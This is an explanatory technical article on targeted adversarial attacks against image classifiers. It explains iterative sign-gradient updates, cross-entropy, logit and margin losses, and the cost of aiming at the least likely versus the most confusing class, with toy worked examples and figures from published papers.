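# Targeted adversarial attacks on the least likely or most confusing class, and their limits

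## What is a targeted attack, and what does it use from the model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model labels it wrongly. With images, the alteration, or perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. A photograph of a dog looks unchanged, for example, but the model labels it a cat or an aeroplane. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Attackers commonly choose either the class to which the model gave the lowest probability on the unaltered image or the wrong class to which it gave the highest.

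Most attacks, targeted or not, use only the model's output scores. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) argue in *FDA* that this is a weakness because such attacks change the label but leave much of the information about the original object intact inside the network. They argue that an attack aimed at the network's internal workings does more damage.

### From pixels to scores

A neural network for images is a chain of functions. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, write it as

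$$f(x) = f^{(k)}(\cdots f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x)))$$

where $x$ is the image, a long list of pixel values, and each $f^{(i)}$ is one layer. The first layer turns the pixels into a new list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and so on. These intermediate numbers are the hidden features, also called internal representations, and they encode things like edges, textures and larger structures. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

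$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy classifier knows four classes and receives a photograph of a husky.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 5 | 72.1% | 0.33 |
| Malamute | 4 | 26.5% | 1.33 |
| Tabby cat | 1 | 1.3% | 4.33 |
| Airliner | −2 | 0.07% | 7.33 |

The source class is the label the model gives to the unaltered image, in this case husky. The most confusing class (MC) is the wrong class with the highest probability, in this case malamute, and the least likely class (LL) is airliner.

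The last column shows the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to class $y$ for image $X$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write it as $J(X, y) = -\log p(y|X)$ in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on correct labels, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one entry per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers.

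A class boundary is the set of images on which two classes tie for the highest logit. For the husky photograph, the husky logit is 1 unit higher than the malamute logit and 7 units higher than the airliner logit. These gaps only roughly indicate how much the pixels must change to reach each boundary, because the same small change in the image can shift some logits more than others.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any single pixel value may change, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less, which people see as faint noise, if they notice it at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have a large effect. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, then raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and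 lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. This increase grows with $n$ even when ε stays fixed, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train, so a perturbation built for a linear model should work on them too.

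### What the attacker knows and wants

In this literature, the attacker can change only the image, not the model's weights or training data. Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and weights, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker can observe only the model's outputs. With white-box access, computing the gradient is routine.

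A black-box attacker has no direct access to the model's gradients. An attacker who can query the model can search for a perturbation with gradient-free optimisation. Otherwise, the attacker can train a surrogate model on similar data, compute the perturbation on the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, still lists white-box and black-box evasion attacks separately and gives transferability its own heading.

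*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) formally defines untargeted and targeted attacks. Let $y$ be the correct label of an image $x$ that the model $f$ classifies correctly. An untargeted adversarial image $x^*$ is close to $x$ and satisfies $f(x^*) \neq y$. A targeted one is close to $x$ and satisfies $f(x^*) = y^*$, where the attacker chose the target class $y^*$ beforehand. Typically, an untargeted attacker changes the image to raise the loss $J(x, y)$, and a targeted attacker changes it to lower $J(x, y^*)$.

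With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. With four, an untargeted attack on the husky will probably end at malamute, where the gap in score is smallest, while an attack aimed at airliner has to close a gap seven times as large. Targeted attacks are harder, and Yuan and colleagues note that an attacker can produce an untargeted attack by running several targeted ones and keeping whichever needs the smallest perturbation.

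The idea of deliberately fooling a classifier predates deep learning, and Yuan and colleagues trace it back through work on spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their attack was already targeted. For an image $x$ and a chosen label $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ such that the classifier $f$ gives $f(x + r) = l$. Using an approximate search, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled them "ostrich". A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step along the sign of the gradient. Kurakin and colleagues then repeated that step in small increments and aimed it at the least likely class. They tested adversarial images made by several methods and found that many still fooled the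 classifier after being printed and photographed.

### Two ways to count success

Most experiments on this subject use the subset of ImageNet from a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,000 classes, none of which is a subtype of another, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in the 2012 version. That year the organisers replaced 90 of the earlier classes with dog breeds, and the set now has 120 breeds. A model can therefore make mistakes that hardly anyone would mind. Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the least likely class to avoid such uninteresting mistakes, and gave confusing two breeds of sled dog as an example.

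The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, even if the new label isn't the target. The targeted success rate is the share of images that end up with the target label. Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs of dogs to make a model label them all "airliner". If the model labels 85 as other breeds of dog, 5 as airliners, and 10 as it did before, the fooling rate is 90% and the targeted success rate is 5%.

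Gaps of this kind turn up in real results. Ganeshan and colleagues ran a least-likely-class attack, with a budget of 8 and five steps, on a network whose developers had trained it to resist attacks. The attack changed the label of 51.1% of the images. How many reached the target can be bounded from another of their measures, the new label's old rank (NLOR), which is the rank that the newly predicted class held before the attack. An image that reaches the least likely class has an NLOR of 1,000, because that class started in last place. Every other fooled image has an NLOR of at least 2. The mean over the fooled images was 20.6, so if a share $p$ of them reached the target,

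$$1000p + 2(1 - p) \leq 20.6$$

and $p$ is at most 1.9%. Out of all the images attacked, fewer than one in a hundred can have ended where the attacker aimed. The same kind of attack did far better against an ordinary Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, even with half the budget: it fooled the model on 89.1% of images with a mean NLOR of 599. Even there the same calculation caps the targeted successes at about 60% of the fooled images.

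An adversarial image moved to another model can also cause a misclassification without reaching its target. Liu and colleagues took 100 images and five ImageNet networks, and chose for each image a target far in meaning from the true class. Untargeted images computed by optimisation on one network fooled each of the others between 61% and 95% of the time, with rather large perturbations. Targeted images computed with the methods of the time almost never received their target label from a second network. Some transfer rates are calculated only over images that had already succeeded on the surrogate, so a high rate can coexist with few successes overall. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports its rates for misclassification and for reaching the target this way.

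### What the output scores leave open

An output-level attack has an objective that depends only on logits or probabilities, and so only on where the image lies relative to the class boundaries. Such an attack need not be black-box. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient backwards through every layer, which involves all the weights and hidden features, but only to calculate how changing the pixels changes the scores. Two altered images with identical logits have the same objective value, even if their hidden features are very different.

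For the cross-entropy loss with target class $t$, the derivative with respect to the logit of class $j$ is $p_j - 1$ if $j = t$ and $p_j$ otherwise, where $p_j$ is the model's probability for class $j$. For the husky photograph with airliner as the target, lowering the loss therefore pushes the airliner logit up with a strength of 0.999, the husky logit down with 0.721 and the malamute logit down with 0.265. The source class, husky, is pushed down only because it competes with the target for probability. That push weakens as husky's probability falls, and once airliner has nearly all the probability, the push on every logit is close to zero.

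If the attack raises the airliner logit from −2 to 6 and leaves the other three unchanged, airliner has a probability of 66% and husky 24%. The image counts as a success under both success rates, even though the husky logit has not dropped and husky is now the model's second choice.

Whether the model has been deceived depends on what "deceived" means. In the simplest sense, a perturbation deceives a model when it changes the model's answer, and the two success rates measure only that.

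A more demanding sense is that the perturbation removes the traces of the original object, so that neither the remaining scores nor the hidden features still point to a husky. For the scores, Ganeshan and colleagues proposed the old label's new rank (OLNR), which is the rank of the source class after the attack. In the toy case it is 2, about as low as it can be for a fooled image. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) uses a similar idea in its fooling rate, counting an attack as successful only if the source class has dropped out of the top K. This is the ordinary fooling rate when K is 1, and the toy attack would fail when K is 5. Ranks still describe only the outputs, so a husky score in 400th place is some evidence, but not proof, that the hidden features no longer point to a husky.

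A perturbation can also deceive by making the image resemble a real member of the target class inside the network. An image with the label "airliner" need not do so; its hidden features may be unlike those of any actual photograph of an airliner and merely fall on the right side of the boundary. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack by Sabour and others that makes this resemblance its goal. It starts from a real picture $x_t$ of another class and a chosen layer $l$, and looks for an altered image $x'$ within the budget that minimises

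$$\|f_l(x') - f_l(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $f_l$ stands for the hidden features at that layer. No class label appears in the formula. This is a feature-level attack, and so is the one that Ganeshan and colleagues proposed, although theirs disrupts the existing features and has no target picture to imitate.

An output-level objective includes a term only for the changed answer. The logits are computed from the hidden features, so the label cannot change unless the last hidden features change. The objective does not specify how far these features move, or whether they move towards those of real airliners or just away from the husky's side of a decision boundary.

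## How does the attack push an image toward a chosen class?

The attacker changes each pixel value slightly, in whichever direction makes the target class more probable. The quickest attack does this once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write it as

$$X^{adv} = X - \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{target}))$$

where $\nabla_X J$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss $J$ with respect to the image $X$. The rule works for any target. They used it with the least likely class and with a random one.

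### The update rule

If an entry in the gradient is positive, raising the corresponding pixel value would make the target less probable. The attacker wants the target to be more probable, so the minus sign makes the attack lower that value instead. The sign function turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero entry moves by exactly ε.

Throwing away the sizes of the entries looks wasteful, but it makes the best use of a budget that limits each pixel value separately. If $g_i$ is the gradient entry for pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value, the loss changes by approximately

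$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Each $\delta_i$ can independently take any value between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore lowest when every $\delta_i$ equals $-\epsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i)$, and the loss then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute entries. Suppose an image has three pixel values with gradient entries 0.5, −0.02 and 0.003, and ε is 1. The sign step lowers the loss by 0.523. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that the largest change is also 1, lowers it by 0.501. The difference is small here, but it adds up over the many thousands of values in a real image.

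This calculation treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only near the original image. The gradient changes as the pixels change, so a single step of 16 units follows directions that may be wrong by the time it lands. The iterative attack takes small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. For the least likely class, Kurakin and colleagues write

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \quad X_{N+1}^{adv} = Clip_{X,\epsilon}\{X_N^{adv} - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{LL}))\}$$

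with a step size $\alpha$ of 1, so that no pixel value moves by more than one unit at a time. The attacker finds $y_{LL}$ once, on the unaltered image, and keeps it for the whole attack, even if another class drops to last place along the way.

The clipping function brings back any value that has left the permitted range. For an original value $X$ and an altered value $X'$, it returns

$$\min\{255, \; X + \epsilon, \; \max\{0, \; X - \epsilon, \; X'\}\}$$

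With a budget of 16, a value that began at 100 must stay between 84 and 116, and one that began at 250 must stay between 234 and 255. The steps and the pixel values in a stored image are all whole numbers, so the attacker can save the result without rounding.

The number of steps is $\min(\epsilon + 4, 1.25\epsilon)$. This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. Above 16, $\epsilon + 4$ is the smaller expression. Kurakin and colleagues chose the formula heuristically, to give pixel values enough steps to reach the edge of the budget without requiring too much computation. At a budget of 16, a value that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge in 16 steps, and one that takes two steps in the wrong direction can still reach it in 20.

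Attacking in small steps lowers accuracy much more than attacking in one step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an ordinary Inception-v3 classified 78% of unaltered ImageNet validation images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 29.5% under the one-step least-likely-class attack with a budget of 16, and to 0.7% under the iterative attack with the same budget. These figures count all misclassifications, including those where the model didn't choose the target class, and none of the update rules guarantees a misclassification.

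An untargeted attacker uses almost the same rule, with two changes. The loss refers to the correct class instead of the target, and the minus sign becomes a plus:

$$X_{N+1}^{adv} = Clip_{X,\epsilon}\{X_N^{adv} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true}))\}$$

With a budget of 16, this rule left 25.9% of the images correctly classified, far more than the iterative attack on the least likely class. Aiming at a remote class was therefore the better way to cause any mistake, at least on this network and with this number of steps.

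### From the loss to the logits

Which classes the attack favours depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which the previous section stated without deriving it. To derive it, write the loss for target $t$ in terms of the logits:

$$J = -\log p_t = -\log \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = -z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Now raise the logit of class $j$ a little. The term $-z_t$ changes only if $j$ is the target, and then its derivative is −1. The derivative of the logarithm is $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the probability $p_j$. Adding the two gives

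$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = t \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker moves against the gradient, so the push on each logit is the negative of this derivative. The target logit is pushed up with strength $1 - p_t$, which equals the total downward push on the other logits.

Suppose the toy classifier from the previous section receives a clearer photograph of a husky, and its logits are now 6 for husky, 5 for malamute, 1 for tabby cat and −3 for airliner. The table shows the push on each logit at the first step of three attacks.

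| Class | Logit | Probability | Push, target airliner | Push, target malamute | Push, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 6 | 0.727 | −0.727 | −0.727 | −0.273 |
| Malamute | 5 | 0.268 | −0.268 | +0.732 | +0.268 |
| Tabby cat | 1 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Airliner | −3 | 0.0001 | +0.9999 | −0.0001 | +0.0001 |

When the target is malamute, more than 99% of the downward push falls on husky, so the attack depends almost entirely on the malamute and husky logits. When the target is airliner, 73% of the push falls on husky and 27% on malamute. Malamute matters here because lowering the husky logit alone would put malamute in first place.

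The untargeted attack lowers the score for husky and raises the scores for all other classes. Malamute gets 98% of the upward push, which is why such an attack tends to end at the most confusing class. Unlike a targeted push, the untargeted push starts weak, while the model still gives husky a high probability, and grows as the attack succeeds.

The attacker can't set logits directly. Each pixel value affects all of them at once, and the chain rule combines these effects:

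$$\nabla_X J = (p_t - 1)\nabla_X z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \nabla_X z_i$$

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give this formula for the correct class, and it has the same form for a target. Imagine a pixel value that, when raised by one unit, raises the husky logit by 0.02 and the malamute logit by 0.03, lowers the airliner logit by 0.01, and leaves tabby cat alone. For an attack on airliner, its gradient entry is

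$$0.727 \times 0.02 + 0.268 \times 0.03 + 0.9999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.033$$

which is positive, so the attacker lowers the value. For an attack on malamute, the entry is $0.727 \times 0.02 - 0.732 \times 0.03$, or about −0.007, so the attacker raises it. The same pixel moves in opposite directions depending on the target, even though both attacks push the husky logit down equally hard.

The gradient can also be followed back only as far as the last hidden layer, which is closer to the question of what happens to the traces of the original object. In most image classifiers, the logit of class $i$ is $z_i = w_i^\top \phi + b_i$, where $\phi$ is the list of features in the last hidden layer, $w_i$ is a list of weights for the class and $b_i$ is a constant. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, show that the cross-entropy loss then pulls the features in the direction

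$$\sum_{i \neq t} p_i (w_t - w_i)$$

Each term points towards the target class's weights and away from those of one other class, and the classes to which the model currently assigns high probability contribute the most.

Suppose that the weights for husky and malamute share a part $d$, which responds to dogs in general, and differ only in the rest. With malamute as the target, the dominant term is $0.727(w_{malamute} - w_{husky})$, where $d$ cancels out, so the attack gains almost nothing by suppressing features that all dogs share. With airliner as the target, both dog classes appear with a minus sign and the direction contains $-0.995d$, so an attack toward a remote class pushes against general dog features. This is the direction in which the loss falls fastest, but it may not be possible to move the features that way by changing pixels. The attack can also stop once airliner has the highest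 logit.

### Other objectives

Cross-entropy is the usual loss because training already uses it, but an attacker can choose a different one. The simplest is the target's logit with a minus sign in front:

$$L_{logit} = -z_t$$

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) recommends this loss for targeted attacks that have to transfer to another model. Throughout the attack, its derivative is −1 for the target's logit and zero for every other logit. For the husky photograph with airliner as the target, the loss pushes the airliner logit up with strength 1 and does not push on the husky or malamute logits, so the attack succeeds by raising the airliner logit above them. Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 images during such an attack on ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet network. The target's logit kept rising, but with many steps the logits of other classes also rose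 considerably.

In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) regard ignoring the original class as a defect, because an image can get close to the target class without getting far from the original one, so that another model still recognises the original object. They add a second term to the loss, called a triplet loss, which falls as the logits point more towards the target class than towards the true one. This is still an output-level attack, since the term depends only on the logits, but it now explicitly aims to move the image away from its original class.

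The margin loss compares the target with its strongest rival. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define it as

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t, \; -\kappa\right)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, the logits are those of $x'$, and κ is the lead that the attacker wants the target to have. For the husky photograph with airliner as the target, the strongest rival is husky, and the loss is 6 − (−3) = 9. The attack pushes airliner up and husky down with equal strength. If husky falls below malamute, the downward push switches to malamute. Once airliner leads by κ, the loss stops falling and both pushes vanish.

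Like Szegedy and colleagues before them, Carlini and Wagner fix no budget and look for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that reaches the target. They do this by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes, so one pixel may change a lot if most others change little. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes. If it is too large, the attack crosses the boundary with a bigger perturbation than it needs. In a trial on handwritten digits, attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with $c$ above 1 always succeeded but used larger perturbations.

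Carlini and Wagner therefore search for a value of $c$ just large enough for the attack to succeed. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value. That is 200,000 steps per image, compared with 20 for the iterative least-likely-class attack at a budget of 16. Most of the 10,000 steps were a precaution, since 1,000 were nearly always enough to come within 5% of the best result.

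Carlini and Wagner normally set κ to zero, so their objective does not reward going past the decision boundary, and the target class ends up barely ahead of the next class. That class may well be the source class, in which case the smallest perturbation that changes the label hides the original object poorly, even judging by the logits alone. Raising κ gives the target a larger lead but requires a larger perturbation.

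One experiment compared seven loss functions on 1,000 digit images. With randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy and the margin loss both succeeded every time, but the average perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. Perturbation size here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy's perturbations were about a quarter larger, and the gap was similar for the easiest and hardest targets. Some losses defined on the model's output probabilities often failed to produce the target class. One that tried to raise the target's probability to 0.5 succeeded for 55% of the random targets and 24% of the hardest.

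They attribute such failures to the target's probability staying almost flat near the original image and then rising sharply. To check this, they moved in a straight line from original images to adversarial ones. The target's logit rose almost linearly, and a softmax turns a linear rise in a logit into an S-shaped rise in probability. For the husky photograph, the derivative of the airliner probability with respect to its own logit is $p_t(1 - p_t)$, or about 0.0001. The constant $c$ must therefore be enormous for the attack to make progress at first, but that value is far too large once the probability starts to climb.

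Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but the derivation above doesn't support it. The derivative of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the airliner logit is −0.9999 at the start of the attack, because taking the logarithm cancels the flatness. A more likely reason for the larger perturbations is that cross-entropy continues to fall after the image has crossed the boundary, so part of the perturbation goes into making the model more confident in a label it already gives.

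### When the target is nearly certain

The next table continues the attack on airliner and compares how the push on the target changes under the three losses. To keep the arithmetic simple, only the airliner logit rises, and the other three stay at 6, 5 and 1.

| Airliner logit | Airliner probability | Push, cross-entropy | Push, logit loss | Push, margin loss with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |
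| 5 | 0.211 | 0.789 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.843 | 0.157 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that this fading gradient makes a cross-entropy attack hard to improve with more steps, whereas the constant push of the logit loss lets the attack keep improving. This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to change the label on a model they can inspect, because the image reaches the target class long before progress slows. The fading gradient is a problem when the target class has to score far above the others, for instance because the image must fool a different model. More recent papers on attacks of this kind, including *S⁴ST* (2024) and *Everywhere Attack* (2025), treat the vanishing gradient as a known obstacle.

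The argument is incomplete for a sign step, however. Taking the common factor out of the gradient gives

$$-\nabla_X J = (1 - p_t)\left(\nabla_X z_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i \nabla_X z_i\right), \quad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the probability that the target has not yet taken. The factor $1 - p_t$ is the same for every pixel, and multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign. Each pixel value therefore still moves by one full unit when the target's probability is 0.9999, just as it did at the start. Only the bracket decides which way it moves.

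The bracket does not shrink. In the table, $q$ is 0.73 for husky and 0.27 for malamute in every row, because those shares depend only on the logits of the other classes. Plain sign steps with cross-entropy and with the logit loss are therefore the same size but point in different directions. The cross-entropy step keeps raising the airliner logit relative to a weighted average of the other logits, whereas the logit-loss step raises the airliner logit regardless of the other logits.

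The size of the gradient can still cause problems in attacks that use momentum. These attacks add each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and take the sign of the total, which smooths out erratic steps. If the attacker adds the gradients without rescaling them, the large early ones can outweigh the small late ones, and the pixels keep changing in directions that suited an earlier version of the image. Momentum attacks usually rescale every gradient to the same overall size before adding it. Even so, Li and colleagues found that successive perturbations, averaged over ten images, became very similar in the last of 20 steps, which they call "noise curing". They think a fixed direction helps an untargeted attack, which only has to leave the original class, but hinders a targeted one, which has to reach a particular region.

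Rounding is the other way a fading gradient can weaken the attack. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a very small gradient entry can round to exactly zero. Its sign is then zero, and the attack stops changing that pixel. Croce and Hein demonstrated this with an untargeted attack on a network that classified small images and was extremely confident in its correct answers. Almost every gradient entry was zero from the first step, and the attack achieved little. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, the same attack worked much better.

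A targeted attack on such a model starts with the pushes on both the source and target classes at full strength, because the source has a probability near 1 and the target near 0. The rounding problem arises later, once the target is nearly certain. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $p_t$ rounds to 1 when the target leads a single rival by about 17 logits, so the upward push on the target becomes exactly zero. Smaller rounding errors can occur earlier. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) separately analyses the phase before a targeted attack has succeeded. It splits the gradient into differences between neighbouring classes in the ranking and bounds the error in each.

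Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. For source class $y$ and target $t$, the attacker maximises

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. For the husky photograph with airliner as the target, this is −9/7, or about −1.29, and it would still be −1.29 if every logit were ten times as large.

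Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but softened it by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. They had found that in ordinary cross-entropy attacks on ResNet-50, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few steps and then stopped growing, and further steps lowered the logits of the target and its rivals together. With $T$ set to 5 or 20, the lead kept growing, much as it did with the logit loss.

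They attribute the stall to the vanishing gradient, and the toy example shows why a temperature helps. At a temperature of 5, an airliner logit of 16 gives a probability of 77% instead of 99.994%, so the gradient is still substantial. But the temperature also changes the direction of the step. Husky's share of the downward push falls from 73% to 46%, and tabby cat's rises from less than 1% to 17%. The attack now widens the target's lead over all the other classes, including some that were never close to winning. The improvement could come from the stronger gradient, the change in direction, or both, and changing the temperature alone can't show which.

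## How is the target class chosen, and what does each choice cost?

The update rules in the previous section work for any target, so the attacker has to pick one. The usual choices depend only on the probabilities that the model assigns to the unaltered image $X$. The least likely class is

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{k} \; p(k|X)$$

and the most confusing class is the most probable one apart from the source class $y$:

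$$y_{MC} = \arg\max_{k \neq y} \; p(k|X)$$

An attacker can also draw the target at random, giving every class except the source the same chance.

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) defines the most confusing class as the wrong class with the lowest cross-entropy loss, which is also the wrong class with the highest probability. A class is wrong here if it differs from the correct label $y$, even if the model predicts it. So if the model mistakes a husky for a malamute, the most confusing class is malamute, which the model already predicts. Many experiments attack only images that the model classifies correctly, and then it makes no difference whether the most confusing class is defined relative to the correct label or the model's prediction.

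The remaining option is to attack every wrong class and compare the results. Carlini and Wagner use this to define a best case, the wrong class that is easiest to reach, and a worst case, the one that is hardest. Their average case is a wrong class drawn at random. On ImageNet, attacking every wrong class would take 999 attacks per image, so they drew 100 classes at random and took the easiest and hardest of those. The sample contains the hardest of all 999 classes only about 10% of the time. On average, the hardest class in the sample is about the tenth hardest overall.

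### A graver mistake or a nearer boundary

Kurakin and colleagues targeted the least likely class to avoid minor errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They thought untargeted attacks were good enough for datasets with a few very different classes, such as the ten digits. On ImageNet, a well-trained classifier usually gives its lowest probability to a class very unlike the object pictured, so an attack targeting that class might cause a dog to be labelled as an aeroplane.

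The least likely class is usually far from the true class, but it is not necessarily the one a person would find most absurd. At least 900 of the 1,000 classes must have a probability below 1%, and small differences in their logits determine which comes last.

Attackers may target the most confusing class because it is usually easier to reach. Wang and Zhang prefer it when generating images for adversarial training, arguing that a slight change can rarely turn an image into a visually very different class. A successful attack that targets this class always has an NLOR of 2, the lowest value possible for a fooled image, and on ImageNet it may well only swap one breed of sled dog for another, which Kurakin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

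### The distance to a class boundary

How near a class is can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, where the logit of class $i$ is $z_i = w_i^\top x + b_i$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the source class's lead over the target $t$ from $z_y - z_t$ to

$$z_y - z_t + (w_y - w_t)^\top \delta$$

The two classes tie when this is zero, so the perturbation has to satisfy

$$(w_y - w_t)^\top \delta = -(z_y - z_t)$$

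By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side can't be larger in size than $\|w_y - w_t\| \, \|\delta\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Hence

$$\|\delta\| \geq \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|}$$

The perturbation has exactly this length when it points from the source class's weights towards the target's. This length is the distance from the image to the boundary between the two classes. If the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, the same argument gives the smallest ε that produces a tie, with the sum of the absolute weight differences in the denominator.

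The logit gap is divided by how quickly it can close as the image changes. Similar classes tend to have similar weights, so the gap between them closes slowly.

In the husky example from the previous section, the logits are 6 for husky, 5 for malamute, 1 for tabby cat and −3 for airliner. Suppose the classifier is linear and the weight differences have the lengths in the table.

| Target | Logit gap | Length of weight difference | Distance to boundary |
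|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tabby cat | 5 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Airliner | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The gap to airliner is nine times the gap to malamute, but the airliner boundary is only three times as far away. Tabby cat has a higher probability than airliner but is harder to reach. The least likely class is therefore only a proxy for the hardest class to reach, and the most confusing class is likewise only a proxy for the easiest.

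Even these distances may be too short, because the target must beat every other class as well as the source. Suppose the weight differences husky minus malamute and husky minus airliner are at an angle of 60 degrees. The shortest perturbation that makes airliner tie with husky has length 3, but it also lowers husky relative to malamute by 1.5 logits. Malamute started one logit behind husky, so it now leads both classes by half a logit, and the image is classified as malamute instead of airliner. To reach airliner, the attacker needs a slightly different perturbation of length 3.06, which makes all three logits equal.

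A deep network has no fixed weight differences, but a similar formula gives a lower limit on the distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that a perturbation can't reach class $t$ if its length is below

$$\min\left\{\frac{z_y - z_t}{L}, \; R\right\}$$

where $L$ is the greatest length that the gradient of $z_y - z_t$ has anywhere within a distance $R$ of the image. For a linear model the gradient is $w_y - w_t$ everywhere, and the fraction is the boundary distance derived above.

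Finding $L$ exactly would mean searching a space of 150,528 dimensions. Weng, Zhang and colleagues instead sample 500 batches of 1,024 points around the image, record the largest gradient in each batch, and fit a distribution of extreme values to estimate the true maximum. They call the resulting score CLEVER. For 25% of the images tested on Inception-v3 with the least likely class as the target, the score was larger than the perturbation an attack had found, so it is not a guaranteed lower limit on the perturbation an attack needs.

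### What the choice costs in practice

Weng, Zhang and colleagues also attacked 100 ImageNet images with Carlini and Wagner's method, trying three target classes per image. Every attack succeeded. The table gives the average length of the perturbations.

| Network | Most confusing | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.628 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 |
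| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 |

Reaching the most confusing class took between a third and a half of the perturbation needed for a random class. Moving from a random class to the least likely one increased the perturbation by much less, 6% on Inception-v3, 19% on ResNet-50 and 39% on MobileNet. A random class out of 999 is nearly always a distant target already, so choosing the least likely one adds little.

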